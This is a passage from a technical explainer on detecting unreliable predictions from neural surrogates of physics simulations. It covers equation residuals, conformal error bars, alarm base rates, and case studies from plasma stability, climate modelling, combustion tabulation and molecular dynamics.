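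Checking a total also misses errors that cancel. If the true fractions of three chemicals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the surrogate predicts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, both sets add up to 1. A surrogate built to satisfy a conservation law will pass a check of that law for every input, so passing is no evidence that its predictions are accurate.

### The equation residual

The residual is what remains when the user substitutes a prediction into the governing equation. For a steady two-dimensional flow of constant density, with velocities u and v, one of the equations requires that as much fluid enters each point as leaves it. Its residual is

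r = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y,

which is zero for an exact solution. Unlike a conservation total, a residual has a value at every point, so errors in different places cannot cancel. Calculating it does not require running the code. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) notes its recent use as a measure of uncertainty for neural operators.

A linear equation on a grid has the form Au = f, where A is a matrix and u is the true solution. If the surrogate predicts û, its error is e = û − u, and the residual is

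r = Aû − f = Aû − Au = Ae.

The matrix stretches or shrinks the error by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values, and the smallest is σ_min. It follows that ‖r‖ = ‖Ae‖ ≥ σ_min‖e‖, and therefore, if σ_min is not zero,

‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / σ_min.

If A = diag(1, 0.001) and f = (1, 0.001), the true solution is (1, 1). The prediction (1.01, 1) has a residual of (0.01, 0) and an error of 0.01. The prediction (1, 11) has a residual of the same size, (0, 0.01), but its error is 10, which equals the bound of 0.01/0.001.

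In *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to non-linear equations and note that σ_min can be very small for short waves and for flows with low viscosity. They measured the residual and error of three methods on Kolmogorov flow, a turbulent flow driven by a regular pattern of forces. The first was PINO, a neural operator that also learns from the governing equation. The second was a version of PINO that adjusted its weights for each query to reduce the residual further. The third was their own network, ENS, which takes the residual as an input and learns to correct the prediction.

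| Method | Residual, familiar flows | Error, familiar flows | Residual, new forcing | Error, new forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINO | 3.49 | 8.1% | 12.2 | 70.4% |
| PINO with residual minimised | 0.048 | 21.1% | 0.023 | 20.6% |
| ENS | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.37 | 2.1% |

On familiar flows, minimising the residual made it about 70 times smaller but more than doubled the error. With the new forcing, minimising the residual reduced the error too. In each case, the method with the smallest residual had at least about ten times the error of ENS. But a residual that a method has minimised may be less informative than the residual of an ordinary prediction.

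### How well residuals rank errors

Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, tested residuals as detectors for surrogates of air flow around aerofoils (wing cross-sections). They substituted the predicted velocity, pressure and turbulent viscosity into the flow equations on a 128 × 128 grid, averaged the residual over the field, and calculated its rank correlation with the prediction error. They repeated the test on a second dataset, of slower flow around simple shapes, where the test shapes were larger than any in training.

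| Surrogate | Test cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | familiar aerofoil flows | 0.40 |
| Transolver | familiar aerofoil flows | 0.61 |
| MeshGraphNet | familiar aerofoil flows | 0.85 |
| Fourier neural operator | new Reynolds numbers (ratio of inertia to viscosity) | 0.75 |
| Fourier neural operator | new angles of attack | 0.31 |
| Fourier neural operator | larger shapes | 0.77 |

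The correlation was positive in every test, but a user could not have predicted its size from the familiar cases. It was weakest when the wing was tilted beyond the training range, which is a plausible change in use. Some of the high values are partly due to widely spread errors, which are easier to rank, as Jabbary and Ghanavati acknowledge for MeshGraphNet. Adding a network trained to correct the predictions raised the correlation for new angles from 0.31 to 0.75.

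Training the neural operator on the residual made the residual a weaker detector. When Jabbary and Ghanavati removed it from the training loss, the correlation on familiar flows rose from 0.40 to 0.61, and the errors in velocity and pressure away from the surface fell.

The residual identified the worst tenth of predictions among 200 familiar flows with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for an ensemble of five Transolvers and 0.905 for the two combined. The whole residual check took about 1 millisecond, compared with nearly 4 seconds to produce and correct a prediction, while the ensemble took almost five times as much computation as a single network. The residual was much less useful for locating errors within a field, where its cell-by-cell rank correlation with error was only about 0.2.

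### Coarse grids and poorly chosen points

Even a correct solution can have a large residual on a coarse grid. Jabbary and Ghanavati found that their reference solutions had an average residual of 0.19 on a 128 × 128 grid. That grid is too coarse for the thin layer of slow air next to the wing, and the residual calculation leaves out a term for spatial changes in turbulent viscosity. A uniform flow, as if the wing were not there, is wrong but has a residual of exactly zero. One trained network's predictions had smaller residuals than the reference solutions in 160 of 200 cases because the network smoothed out real detail.

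A small residual is therefore not always a good sign. Users can calculate the residuals of their training solutions on the same grid to see what is normal. *RSI-PDEbench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that solve such equations, likewise treats the residual as a measure of consistency at a given resolution, not as a bound on the error.

The result of a residual check also depends on where the user evaluates the residual. A physics-informed neural network is trained to reduce the residual at chosen points, and can reach a low training loss with a wrong solution. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that the residual was small at those points but not between them. If overfitting is the cause, evaluating the residual at new points would reveal the failure. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, instead attributed such failures to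 32-bit arithmetic, which made the training algorithm stop too early. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic fixed the failures they studied.

### From a residual to an error estimate

When the original equation is linear, r = Ae, so a user can find the prediction's error by solving for e. In the diagonal example, a residual of (0, 0.01) gives an error of (0, 10). But solving for e takes about as much work as solving the original equation.

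The saving can be larger for a non-linear equation, which normally requires a series of linear solves. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) estimates the error with one linear solve, by linearizing the equation around the surrogate's prediction. The estimate is reliable only if the prediction is close enough to the true solution, and this is least certain far from the training data.

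Another approach is to measure the residual differently. For equations like Poisson's, which describes steady heat flow among other things, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) proves that a suitably weighted residual equals the size of the error's gradient. *Variationally correct operator learning* (2025) constructs residuals that bound the error from above and below for several parameter-dependent equations, with constants that depend on the allowed range of parameters. For non-linear equations, *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) corrects for the grid by subtracting the residual of the reference solution. This correction can be used to evaluate a surrogate, but not at a new query, where the user has no reference solution.

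### Outputs that these checks cannot test

Many surrogates do not return enough information for a physics check. The laser surrogate predicts six performance figures, but the equations in Harold describe fields inside the device, so the predictions cannot be substituted into them. A surrogate that returns only the pressure on a car's surface has the same problem, because the flow equations also need the velocity and pressure of the surrounding air. Step-doubling requires predictions over time. A checksum on a single output is a second prediction of the same number, much like an ensemble of two networks that share most of their layers. SmOOD works on single numbers, but it needs held-out runs of the code to train its classifier.

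Some errors do not affect the residual even when the field is complete. The flow equations contain only differences in pressure, so adding the same constant to the pressure everywhere leaves the residual unchanged. Jabbary and Ghanavati also excluded the cells next to the wing, where their calculation gives false values, although errors tend to concentrate there.

A prediction can also satisfy the equations exactly but solve the wrong problem. If a surrogate returns the correct flow for a wing tilted at 5 degrees when the query specified 10, the flow equations still hold throughout the air, so the user also has to check the boundary conditions, and the initial state if the system changes over time. Some equations have several solutions. *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor* (2026) gives the example of the Allen-Cahn equation, which models how two phases of a material separate. A field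 of zeros satisfies it exactly, and a standard physics-informed network consistently converged to that field instead of the solution that matched the numerical solver.

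## Turning a score into an alarm and an error bar

Users need a threshold to turn a detector's score into an alarm for rejecting predictions. To turn the score into an error bar, they need a width, in the units of the output, that indicates how large the error might be. They can set both the threshold and the width with calibration cases, which are inputs they keep out of training.

### Setting the threshold

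A user usually has plenty of familiar inputs but few examples of the bad predictions that the detector should catch. The common solution is to set the threshold from familiar inputs alone. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version with a guarantee. The user decides what share α of familiar queries may raise an alarm, calculates the scores of n calibration cases, and takes the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where

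k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1 per cent, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. A new familiar input then has at most a 1 per cent chance of scoring higher, whichever detector produced the scores. The calibration inputs must not come from the training set, because the members of an ensemble give unusually similar predictions for inputs they were trained on. A threshold taken from those inputs would be too low and raise too many false alarms.

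This method sets how often the detector flags familiar inputs, but not how many bad predictions it misses, because the calibration uses no examples of bad predictions. A detector that returned random numbers could be calibrated the same way, and would then flag 1 per cent of familiar inputs and only 1 per cent of bad predictions. The method also does not limit false alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the surrogate predicts well, such as the reactor at a higher temperature.

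To measure how often a detector misses bad predictions, the user has to collect some by running the simulation code where the surrogate is likely to fail. A small collection proves little, because a detector that catches only 74 per cent of bad predictions has a 1 in 20 chance of catching all of the first ten.

### Base rates

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a surrogate answers 10,000 queries and 100 of its predictions are bad. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the bad predictions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones will raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones.

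| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad predictions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good predictions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15 per cent, are right, because good predictions are 99 times as common as bad ones. The detector misses 10 bad predictions, so a prediction that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 940 chance of being bad, compared with 1 in 100 before the check.

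If π is the share of predictions that are bad, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

With the same detector, this share rises to 67 per cent if a tenth of the predictions are bad, and to 95 per cent if half are. A test set with equal numbers of good and bad predictions therefore makes alarms look much more reliable than they will be in ordinary use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect by applying one detector to three pools of data. In two pools, 82 and 100 per cent of the cases were of the kind the detector was meant to flag, and on average 95.5 per cent of its alarms were right. In the third pool, 10.5 per cent of the cases were of that kind, and only 18.3 per cent of alarms were right, close to the 17.7 per cent predicted by the formula. *Addressing the Pitfalls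 of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of the same mistake with detectors for rare events in engineering.

Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm triggers a run of the simulation code, the user runs it 585 times instead of 10,000. An engineer who investigates each alarm by hand will find nothing wrong about five times in six, and may stop investigating.

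### The split conformal interval

The same argument about ranks gives an error bar. The user trains the surrogate, runs the code on n calibration inputs from the same source as the future queries, and records the errors

e_i = |s(x_i) − c(x_i)|.

For a target coverage of 1 − α, let q be the k-th smallest error, with k as defined above. The error bar for a new query x* is s(x*) ± q. This is the split conformal interval, named after the split between training and calibration data.

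With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest calibration error. If the 99 calibration cases and the new query are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new query's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Leaving ties aside, it is no larger than q exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

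This derivation assumes nothing about the surrogate or the shape of the error distribution. A poor surrogate gets a wide error bar but the same coverage. A 90 per cent target requires at least nine calibration cases. With eight, k is 9, but there is no ninth error, so the bar is infinitely wide.

The argument relies on exchangeability, which is easy to break by accident. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of jet engines from repeated measurements of each engine. When they divided the measurements at random, the same engines appeared in both the training and calibration data, and the calibration errors were smaller than the errors on new engines. Coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than when they kept each engine's measurements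 together. A surrogate trained on snapshots from long simulations could have the same problem, so the user should keep all snapshots from one run in the same set.

### What the 90 per cent averages over

The 90 per cent coverage is an average over both inputs and calibration sets. It does not hold for each input, and a different set of 99 cases would give a different q and therefore a different coverage. Across calibration sets, the coverage on future queries follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 99 cases and a 90 per cent target, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the coverage is usually between 88 and 92 per cent.

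The basic interval has the same width for every input. If the surrogate already produces an uncertainty u(x), such as an ensemble's spread, the user can divide each calibration error by u(x_i), take the k-th smallest ratio as q, and use the interval s(x*) ± q u(x*). The width then varies with u(x*), and q corrects the overall scale.

Such corrections are often necessary. In *ELMO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Gaussian process to imitate BOUT++, a code that calculates how fast instabilities grow at the edge of a fusion plasma. The Gaussian process's error bars should have contained 95.4 per cent of the code's results, but on familiar test cases they contained 86.0 per cent for one set of physical equations and 73.6 per cent for a fuller set.

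### A surrogate for plasma-edge stability

Vakhshouri (2026), in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, tested conformal intervals and alarms together on surrogates for codes that calculate how fast instabilities grow at the edge of a tokamak plasma. A tokamak holds hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. Pressure falls steeply near the plasma's edge, and if it falls too steeply, instabilities grow and expel heat and particles. The codes take minutes to hours for each equilibrium, which is a description of the plasma's shape, pressure and magnetic field.

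The main dataset, KARHU, contains 38,879 simulated equilibria similar to those in JET, a British tokamak. Growth rates range from 0 for a stable plasma to 0.59. Vakhshouri committed to a list of hypotheses and the criteria for passing them, then trained an ensemble of five small networks on the dataset. Vakhshouri makes the plan available on request, and works for dataquanta, the company that developed another surrogate in the study.

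With a random split of the data and a coverage target of 90 per cent, the error bars were ±0.016 and actual coverage was 89.9 per cent. But coverage was 94.7 per cent for stable plasmas and only 78.4 per cent for growth rates above 0.2.

Calibrating each range of outputs separately reduces this imbalance. The user divides the calibration cases into ranges by predicted growth rate, because the true rate is unknown for a new query, and calculates a separate q for each range. Vakhshouri found that this method, called Mondrian calibration, brought coverage to between 88 and 92 per cent in every range. The error bars narrowed to ±0.007 near the border of stability and widened to ±0.023 for strongly unstable plasmas. Each range needs its own calibration cases, so using more ranges requires more runs of the code.

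### New plasma shapes

Vakhshouri then trained and calibrated the ensemble on the 70 per cent of plasmas with the lowest triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the cross-section is. Coverage was 85.3 per cent on the remaining 11,664 plasmas, which had higher triangularity, compared with 90.1 per cent on held-out plasmas with low triangularity.

This is a mild failure, probably because the surrogate remained fairly accurate, with its mean error rising by only 28 per cent. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 kinds of error bar on seven engineering datasets, aiming for 95 per cent coverage and using larger shifts, such as ship speeds above the training range. On familiar data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 per cent of cases in every dataset. After the largest shifts, the 11 methods that always gave a finite bar had average coverage of between 40 and 75 per cent. Coverage fell most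 where the prediction error grew most.

One of their datasets shows why calibration on old cases cannot prevent this. The task was to predict how much heating a building needs, and the training buildings had a window area of at most 25 per cent of their floor area. Models built from decision trees give the same prediction for any value beyond their training range, so they predicted the same heating at 40 per cent as at 25 per cent. The true value was higher, and coverage fell to between 2 and 4 per cent. The conformal versions added a margin to their error bars, but they had learned its size from cases where the predictions were right.

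### Weighting for shifted inputs

If the new queries come from the same region as the calibration cases but in different proportions, weighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the problem using two kinds of input, one with small errors and one with large. If the small-error kind is more common in the calibration data than among the new queries, q will be too small.

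Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each input a weight w(x), which is its density among the new queries divided by its density among the calibration cases. The share of calibration case i is

p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x*)).

The query also has a share, w(x*) divided by the same total. Since its error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The user adds the shares in order of increasing error, and q is the error at which the sum reaches 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this gives the ordinary interval.

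Suppose all 99 calibration cases have a weight of 1 and the query has a weight of 12. The query's share of the total weight is 12/111, or 10.8 per cent, which leaves 89.2 per cent for the known errors. This is less than the 90 per cent required, so the error bar is infinite, as it should be when a query has too few comparable calibration cases.

In practice, the user has to estimate the weights, often by training a classifier to distinguish new queries from old inputs. If the classifier gives x a probability p of being new, the weight of x is proportional to p/(1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aerofoil noise, using the exact weights. Shifting the inputs reduced coverage from 90.2 to 82.2 per cent, and weighting raised it to 90.8 per cent. Weighting also made coverage vary more between trials, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determined q.

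For a mild shift in triangularity, where the old and new shapes overlapped, Vakhshouri found 89.0 per cent coverage without weighting and 91.1 per cent with it. The weighted method returned infinite intervals for 7.7 per cent of these cases, and for 99.7 per cent when the ranges of triangularity did not overlap. Lawal and colleagues had a similar result. Across their five datasets, the method returned infinite intervals for an average of 98 per cent of queries outside the training range.

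But a finite interval can still be unreliable. When Lawal and colleagues used strength tests on young concrete to predict the strength of older concrete, the weighted method gave finite intervals for only 3 per cent of queries, about eight in each trial. Those intervals contained the true value only 67 per cent of the time.

Weighting also assumes that the relation between input and output stays the same. This holds for a deterministic code if the surrogate receives every input that affects the code's output. Vakhshouri also tested a surrogate for BOUT++ that did not receive the plasma's shape or the size of its pressure. Neither this surrogate nor any detector that uses the same inputs can distinguish two plasmas that differ only in those respects.

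### Recalibrating with a few new simulations

The conformal guarantee requires calibration cases that resemble the queries, but they don't have to resemble the training data. A surrogate can therefore have valid error bars in a region where it was never trained. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports guaranteed error bars for neural surrogates even outside their training distribution.

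To apply this to the new plasma shapes, Vakhshouri left the networks unchanged and calculated q from a small random sample of high-triangularity cases. The table gives averages over 200 samples of each size.

| New simulations | Coverage | Half-width of the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | 0.055 |
| 30 | 90.3% | 0.026 |
| 100 | 90.4% | 0.024 |

With 10 cases, q is the largest of the 10 errors, so one unusually bad prediction makes every error bar wide. Using 30 cases halved the width, and adding another 70 made little difference.

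A user who draws only one sample may get coverage below these averages. In the worst 5 per cent of the 30-case samples, coverage was at most 82 per cent. This much variation is normal and does not depend on the surrogate, since the Beta distribution puts the fifth percentile of coverage at about 80 per cent for 30 cases. For 100 cases, the fifth percentile is about 85 per cent.

A cautious user with 30 cases could take the largest error as q. This widens the bar, but coverage would then be below 90 per cent only if all 30 errors fell among the smallest 90 per cent of errors, which has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

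### Alarms on the new shapes

Vakhshouri also tested two alarms on the high-triangularity plasmas, one based on the spread of the five networks' predictions and the other on the Mahalanobis distance of the input from the training data. Each alarm's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores on familiar cases. The AUROC for detecting the new shapes was 0.63 for the spread and 0.73 for the distance. At about the same false alarm rate, the spread flagged 2 per cent of the new cases and the distance flagged 22 per cent.

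The ensemble's spread is a weak detector by this measure. But its AUROC was 0.86 when Vakhshouri counted a case as bad if the true growth rate fell outside the error bar. The two scores differ because the surrogate predicted many of the new shapes well. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) had argued for the second kind of test.

The spread ranked cases well but was not a good alarm. Although 92 per cent of the cases it flagged were outside their error bars, it flagged so few that it caught only about one in eight of the bad predictions. The threshold had been set on familiar cases and was too high to make full use of the ranking.

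Vakhshouri then sent the physics code every case that either alarm flagged. These made up 22.7 per cent of the new cases, and coverage on the rest was 92.5 per cent. On familiar plasmas, the combined false alarm rate was 1.9 per cent. These figures imply that the alarms caught about 60 per cent of the bad predictions and that about 39 per cent of the alarms were right. The tests of failures and routing were not in the advance plan, so they are weaker evidence than the planned tests.

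If the user has a limit in mind, an error bar can also directly trigger a call to the code. Vakhshouri used the BOUT++ surrogate to check 42 operating points against a maximum growth rate. A point passed if its whole error bar was below the limit and failed if the whole bar was above it. If the bar crossed the limit, the point went to BOUT++. Vakhshouri repeated the check for a series of limits. Depending on the limit, the surrogate settled between 43 and 98 per cent of the points, and none of its 289 decisions was wrong. But those decisions reused the same 42 points about seven times each, so they are weaker evidence than 289 independent tests would be.

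### The DIII-D pressure profile

Vakhshouri also tested a KARHU-trained ensemble on equilibria from five real or planned tokamaks. For SPARC, ITER and NSTX, a range check was enough to raise an alarm, because their magnetic field, current, size or shape lay outside the training range.

The equilibrium from DIII-D, an American tokamak, passed that check. All 15 of its global inputs, such as field, current and triangularity, were within the training range. But the spread among the five networks was 0.053, above the threshold of 0.030.

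The cause was the pressure profile, which describes how pressure falls from the centre of the plasma to its edge. At one point between the two, the pressure in DIII-D was 0.32 of its central value, compared with at least 0.59 in 95 per cent of the training equilibria. The networks receive the whole profile as input, so their disagreement could reveal a difference missing from the 15 summary numbers. A range check on the profile itself might have found it too.

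The software withheld its prediction for all five machines. Vakhshouri had no growth rates from KARHU's own code for these equilibria, so the test cannot show how wrong the predictions would have been. Indirect evidence for SPARC comes from a set of SPARC equilibria with growth rates from BOUT++. The KARHU-trained surrogate's predictions had a rank correlation of −0.52 with the BOUT++ results, so it tended to rank the equilibria in the wrong order. The two codes use different physical equations, which may account for part of the disagreement.

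In a separate test with the BOUT++ surrogate, the distance alarm was useless because it flagged all six cases, three tokamaks absent from the training data and three equilibria included in it. Nearly all the training data came from a single plasma geometry, so everything else measured as far away. The ensemble's spread flagged only the three absent tokamaks.

### Hypotheses that failed

Several of Vakhshouri's advance predictions were wrong, including one that coverage on the new shapes would fall below 85 per cent (it was 85.3). The alarms had mixed results as shift detectors.

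Another hypothesis was that using the ensemble to choose which new plasmas to run would reduce the number of simulations needed. Retraining the surrogate to close half the gap to a model trained on all 6,999 available new cases took 119 simulations with random selection and 107 with guided selection. This 10 per cent reduction fell short of the 30 per cent criterion. Both totals include 30 random cases for calibration, because cases selected for being difficult are not exchangeable with ordinary queries. Average coverage was 90 to 94 per cent, partly above the predicted 88 to 92 per cent, but coverage in one guided run fell to 81 per cent.

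Some hypotheses about dataquanta's own surrogate also failed. Its first version was less accurate than the small networks, and a finer grid near the plasma's edge reduced its error by only 4 per cent, short of the required 10. Rescaling the input profiles reduced the error on new shapes by a further 23 per cent, enough for that hypothesis to pass. On in-distribution data, coverage stayed between 89.9 and 90.3 per cent for the small networks and all three versions of this surrogate, while the half-width of the error bars ranged from 0.016 to 0.037.

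Vakhshouri also withdrew an earlier result, a rank correlation of 0.69 between the ensemble's spread and its error, reported in a conference abstract. One of the five networks had not finished training when Vakhshouri calculated it. With all five fully trained, the correlation on familiar data was about zero, because the errors there were nearly uniform and there was little to rank. Vakhshouri now uses a fixed-width conformal error bar for familiar inputs and the spread only as an alarm.

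## Surrogates running inside a simulation

Inside a running simulation, a surrogate's output becomes part of its next input. A small error moves the simulated state slightly away from the training data. The surrogate's next error is then likely to be larger, which moves the state further away.

### Feedback drift

A simple model shows when this gets out of control. Let e be the distance between the simulated state and the correct one, and suppose the correct state always resembles the training data. At each step, the physics multiplies the existing distance by L, and the surrogate adds an error of a + be. Here a is its error on familiar states, and b is how fast its error grows away from them. The distance after the step is

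e_next = (L + b)e + a.

When L = 0.9, the system damps disturbances. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the distance levels off at 0.2. If b is 0.15 instead, the multiplier L + b is 1.05, and the distance exceeds 26 after 100 steps. Both surrogates have the same error on familiar states, so a test on held-out data would not distinguish them.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small disturbances grow even when the code is exact, so no simulation follows the true path for long. A climate simulation can still succeed if its states remain typical of the climate.

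A surrogate can run on its own output for a long time without drifting far. In *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks*, Bonneville, Bieberdorf and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate for the corrosion of an alloy by liquid metal and ran it far beyond the times in its training data. Errors in the main quantities were typically below 5 per cent in the training regime and stayed under 15 per cent in the long runs, and the surrogate was up to 36,000 times faster than the solver. Two features probably helped. Each pass skips 50,000 to 100,000 of the solver's time steps, so there are fewer passes in which errors can accumulate. The software also resets the composition of any metal that the corrosion has not yet reached to its known value.

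### A learned correction in a climate model

In 2022, Sanford and colleagues tested detectors inside a climate model with a learned component. The model's physics code divides the atmosphere into columns about 200 kilometres wide, too wide to resolve thunderstorms. A neural network takes a column's temperature and humidity at 79 levels as input, along with the winds in one version, and adds a correction that should make the column behave as it would in a simulation with a 3-kilometre grid. Although the network only supplements the physics code, its output still affects its later inputs.

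The detector acts as a switch, η, in the equation for each column:

change in column = physics + η × learned correction.

If the column resembles the training data, η is 1. Otherwise it is 0, and the physics code runs alone. Sanford and colleagues simulated a year in about 35,000 steps of 15 minutes each and compared the year's averages with those of the fine-grid simulation. The temperatures are for a height of about 1.5 kilometres.

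| Version | Columns with correction off | Temperature error (K) | Rainfall error (mm per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | all | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| Correction without winds | none | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Correction with winds | none | 2.43 (crashed after 38 days) | 3.39 |
| With winds, range check on temperature | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| With winds, one-class detector on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
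| With winds, one-class detector on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

The range check prevented the crash but gave a far worse climate than the physics code alone. The one-class detector, which draws a boundary around the training data, gave the best results and switched the correction off in half of all columns.

### Why frequent alarms helped

A missed alarm does more harm here than a false one. After a false alarm, one column runs for 15 minutes on the physics code alone, which is a reasonable climate model on its own. A missed alarm lets a bad correction into the simulation, where it affects later steps and neighbouring columns. Switching the correction off early also helps keep the state in the region where it works. In the runs with winds, the share of columns with the correction switched off rose quickly to between 40 and 70 per cent and then stayed fairly stable, so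 the simulation did not end up running on physics alone.

The range check switched the correction off almost as often as the one-class detector on temperature did, yet its error was three times as large, so the number of alarms does not fully explain the error. A column can drift into a very unusual profile before the temperature at any single level leaves its training range, so the range check probably acted too late to prevent the error.

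Sanford and colleagues also varied the detector's threshold. A very strict detector reproduces the physics-only model, and a very lenient one reproduces the uncontrolled correction. The best results came from thresholds between these extremes.

### The error behind the crash

The researchers later found that their software had applied the wind corrections upside down, so the correction for the lowest level went to the highest one. This bug changes how the results above should be read. After they fixed it and also reduced all the corrections towards zero in the upper atmosphere, the version with winds ran for the whole year without a detector. Its temperature error, averaged over four training seeds, was 1.31 K.

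That error was almost the same, at 1.30 K, with the one-class detector, which now switched off 20.6 per cent of columns. But the detector reduced the temperature error at a height of about 12 kilometres from 3.30 to 1.24 K, and the error in the total water vapour above each point from 3.40 to 2.38 kilograms per square metre. The range check acted on only 0.6 per cent of columns and made little difference.

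Much of the detector's original success therefore came from limiting the effects of a programming error. An unexpectedly high alarm rate inside a simulation can mean the surrogate is connected wrongly, and is worth investigating before adjusting the threshold. But some alarms had another cause. The physics-only model settles into a slightly moister climate than the fine-grid simulation, and the detector flagged about 25 per cent of its columns, compared with 2.6 per cent of held-out columns from the reference data. The detector also roughly doubled the time per step.

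### In situ adaptive tabulation

Unlike the climate model, which falls back on fast-running physics, many other simulations fall back on the slow code that the surrogate replaces. Combustion researchers have used this approach since Pope introduced in situ adaptive tabulation in 1997. A flame simulation needs the result of a chemistry calculation in every cell at every step, and many of these calculations are nearly identical. The method starts with an empty table and fills it with results for the states that the simulation reaches.

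Fush, Bonilla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ISAM*, describe the procedure. Each entry in the table holds an input x₀, the code's output f(x₀), the matrix J of the output's derivatives, and an ellipsoid around x₀. For a query x inside the ellipsoid, the software returns the linear estimate

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + J(x − x₀).

If x is outside the ellipsoid, the software runs the code and compares the result with the entry's estimate. If the difference is within the user's tolerance, the ellipsoid grows to include x. Otherwise, x becomes a new entry.

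Suppose the code computes x², the tolerance is 0.01, and the table has one entry at x₀ = 1, where the derivative is 2. The ellipsoid, which is an interval in one dimension, runs from 0.95 to 1.05. A query at 1.04 gets the estimate 1.08, close to the true value of 1.0816. A query at 1.08 falls outside the interval, so the software runs the code, which returns 1.1664. The estimate of 1.16 is within the tolerance, so the software widens the interval to run from 0.92 to 1.08. At 1.3, the estimate of 1.6 differs from the true value of 1.69 by more than the tolerance, so the software adds a new entry.

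Each ellipsoid is a local estimate of the domain of trust, and the software expands it only after measuring an error. This measurement is stronger evidence than distance from the training data, but it is not a guarantee, because after one successful check the larger ellipsoid also includes other points that were not checked.

The speed-up depends on how often the simulation returns to similar states. *Assessment of a transient homogeneous reactor through in situ adaptive tabulation* (2021) reports speed-ups of only 1.7 and 1.0 in two test cases. Running the first case for 50,000 steps raised its speed-up to 5.0, because the code runs less often as the table fills. Pope had reported a long-run speed-up of 1,000.

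The table can also outgrow the computer's memory. Fush and colleagues periodically search it for regions that ellipsoids cover densely, train a small neural network on each region, and delete the entries that the network replaces. The training points come only from inside the ellipsoids, so computing their outputs requires no new runs of the code. Dense coverage is important because deleting the ellipsoids also removes their accuracy check.

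### Molecular dynamics with a quantum code on call

Molecular dynamics simulations use the same idea, with an interatomic potential as the surrogate and a quantum-mechanical calculation as the code. The loop that Chepkasov and colleagues describe has these steps:

1. The potential predicts the forces on the atoms, and a detector scores the arrangement.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the atoms move one time step and the loop starts again.
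3. If the score is above it, the simulation pauses and the software runs the quantum code on the arrangement.
4. The software adds the result to the training data and retrains the potential.
5. The simulation resumes with the new potential.

Unlike the climate model's switch, this loop enlarges the domain of trust as it runs, so alarms should become rarer. For example, while simulating aluminium being heated until it melted, a 2026 program called FALCON ran the quantum code 500 times in the first 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and only 69 times in the next 225. The rate fell from 20 calls per picosecond to 0.3. If each time step lasted one femtosecond, a common choice, the share of steps flagged fell from 2 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

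FALCON uses the variance of a Gaussian process as its detector. A Gaussian process takes longer to retrain as data accumulate, so FALCON divides the data into clusters, fits a separate model to each, and retrains only the model nearest to the new point. The whole procedure took 38.4 hours for 115 atoms of water and carbon nanotube, compared with an estimated 500 days or more using the quantum code throughout.

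The timing of calls to the code matters as much as their frequency. In a simulation of lithium at its melting point, Podryabinkin and Shapeev used the extrapolation grade to trigger calls. The run covered half a microsecond without a failure and needed about 50 additional quantum calculations. For comparison, they added a configuration every 100 steps regardless of its grade. With 1,500 additional calculations, simulations still failed, typically after 150 picoseconds.

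Sometimes the code cannot handle the flagged state. Simulating a dislocation, a line defect in a crystal, may require several thousand atoms, too many for a quantum calculation. Hodapp and Shapeev (2020) cut out the region of about 100 atoms where the potential was extrapolating and adjusted it to form a small repeating crystal. They needed only 20 to 40 such configurations to calculate the stress at which a dislocation moves in tungsten.

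### States that the simulation never reaches

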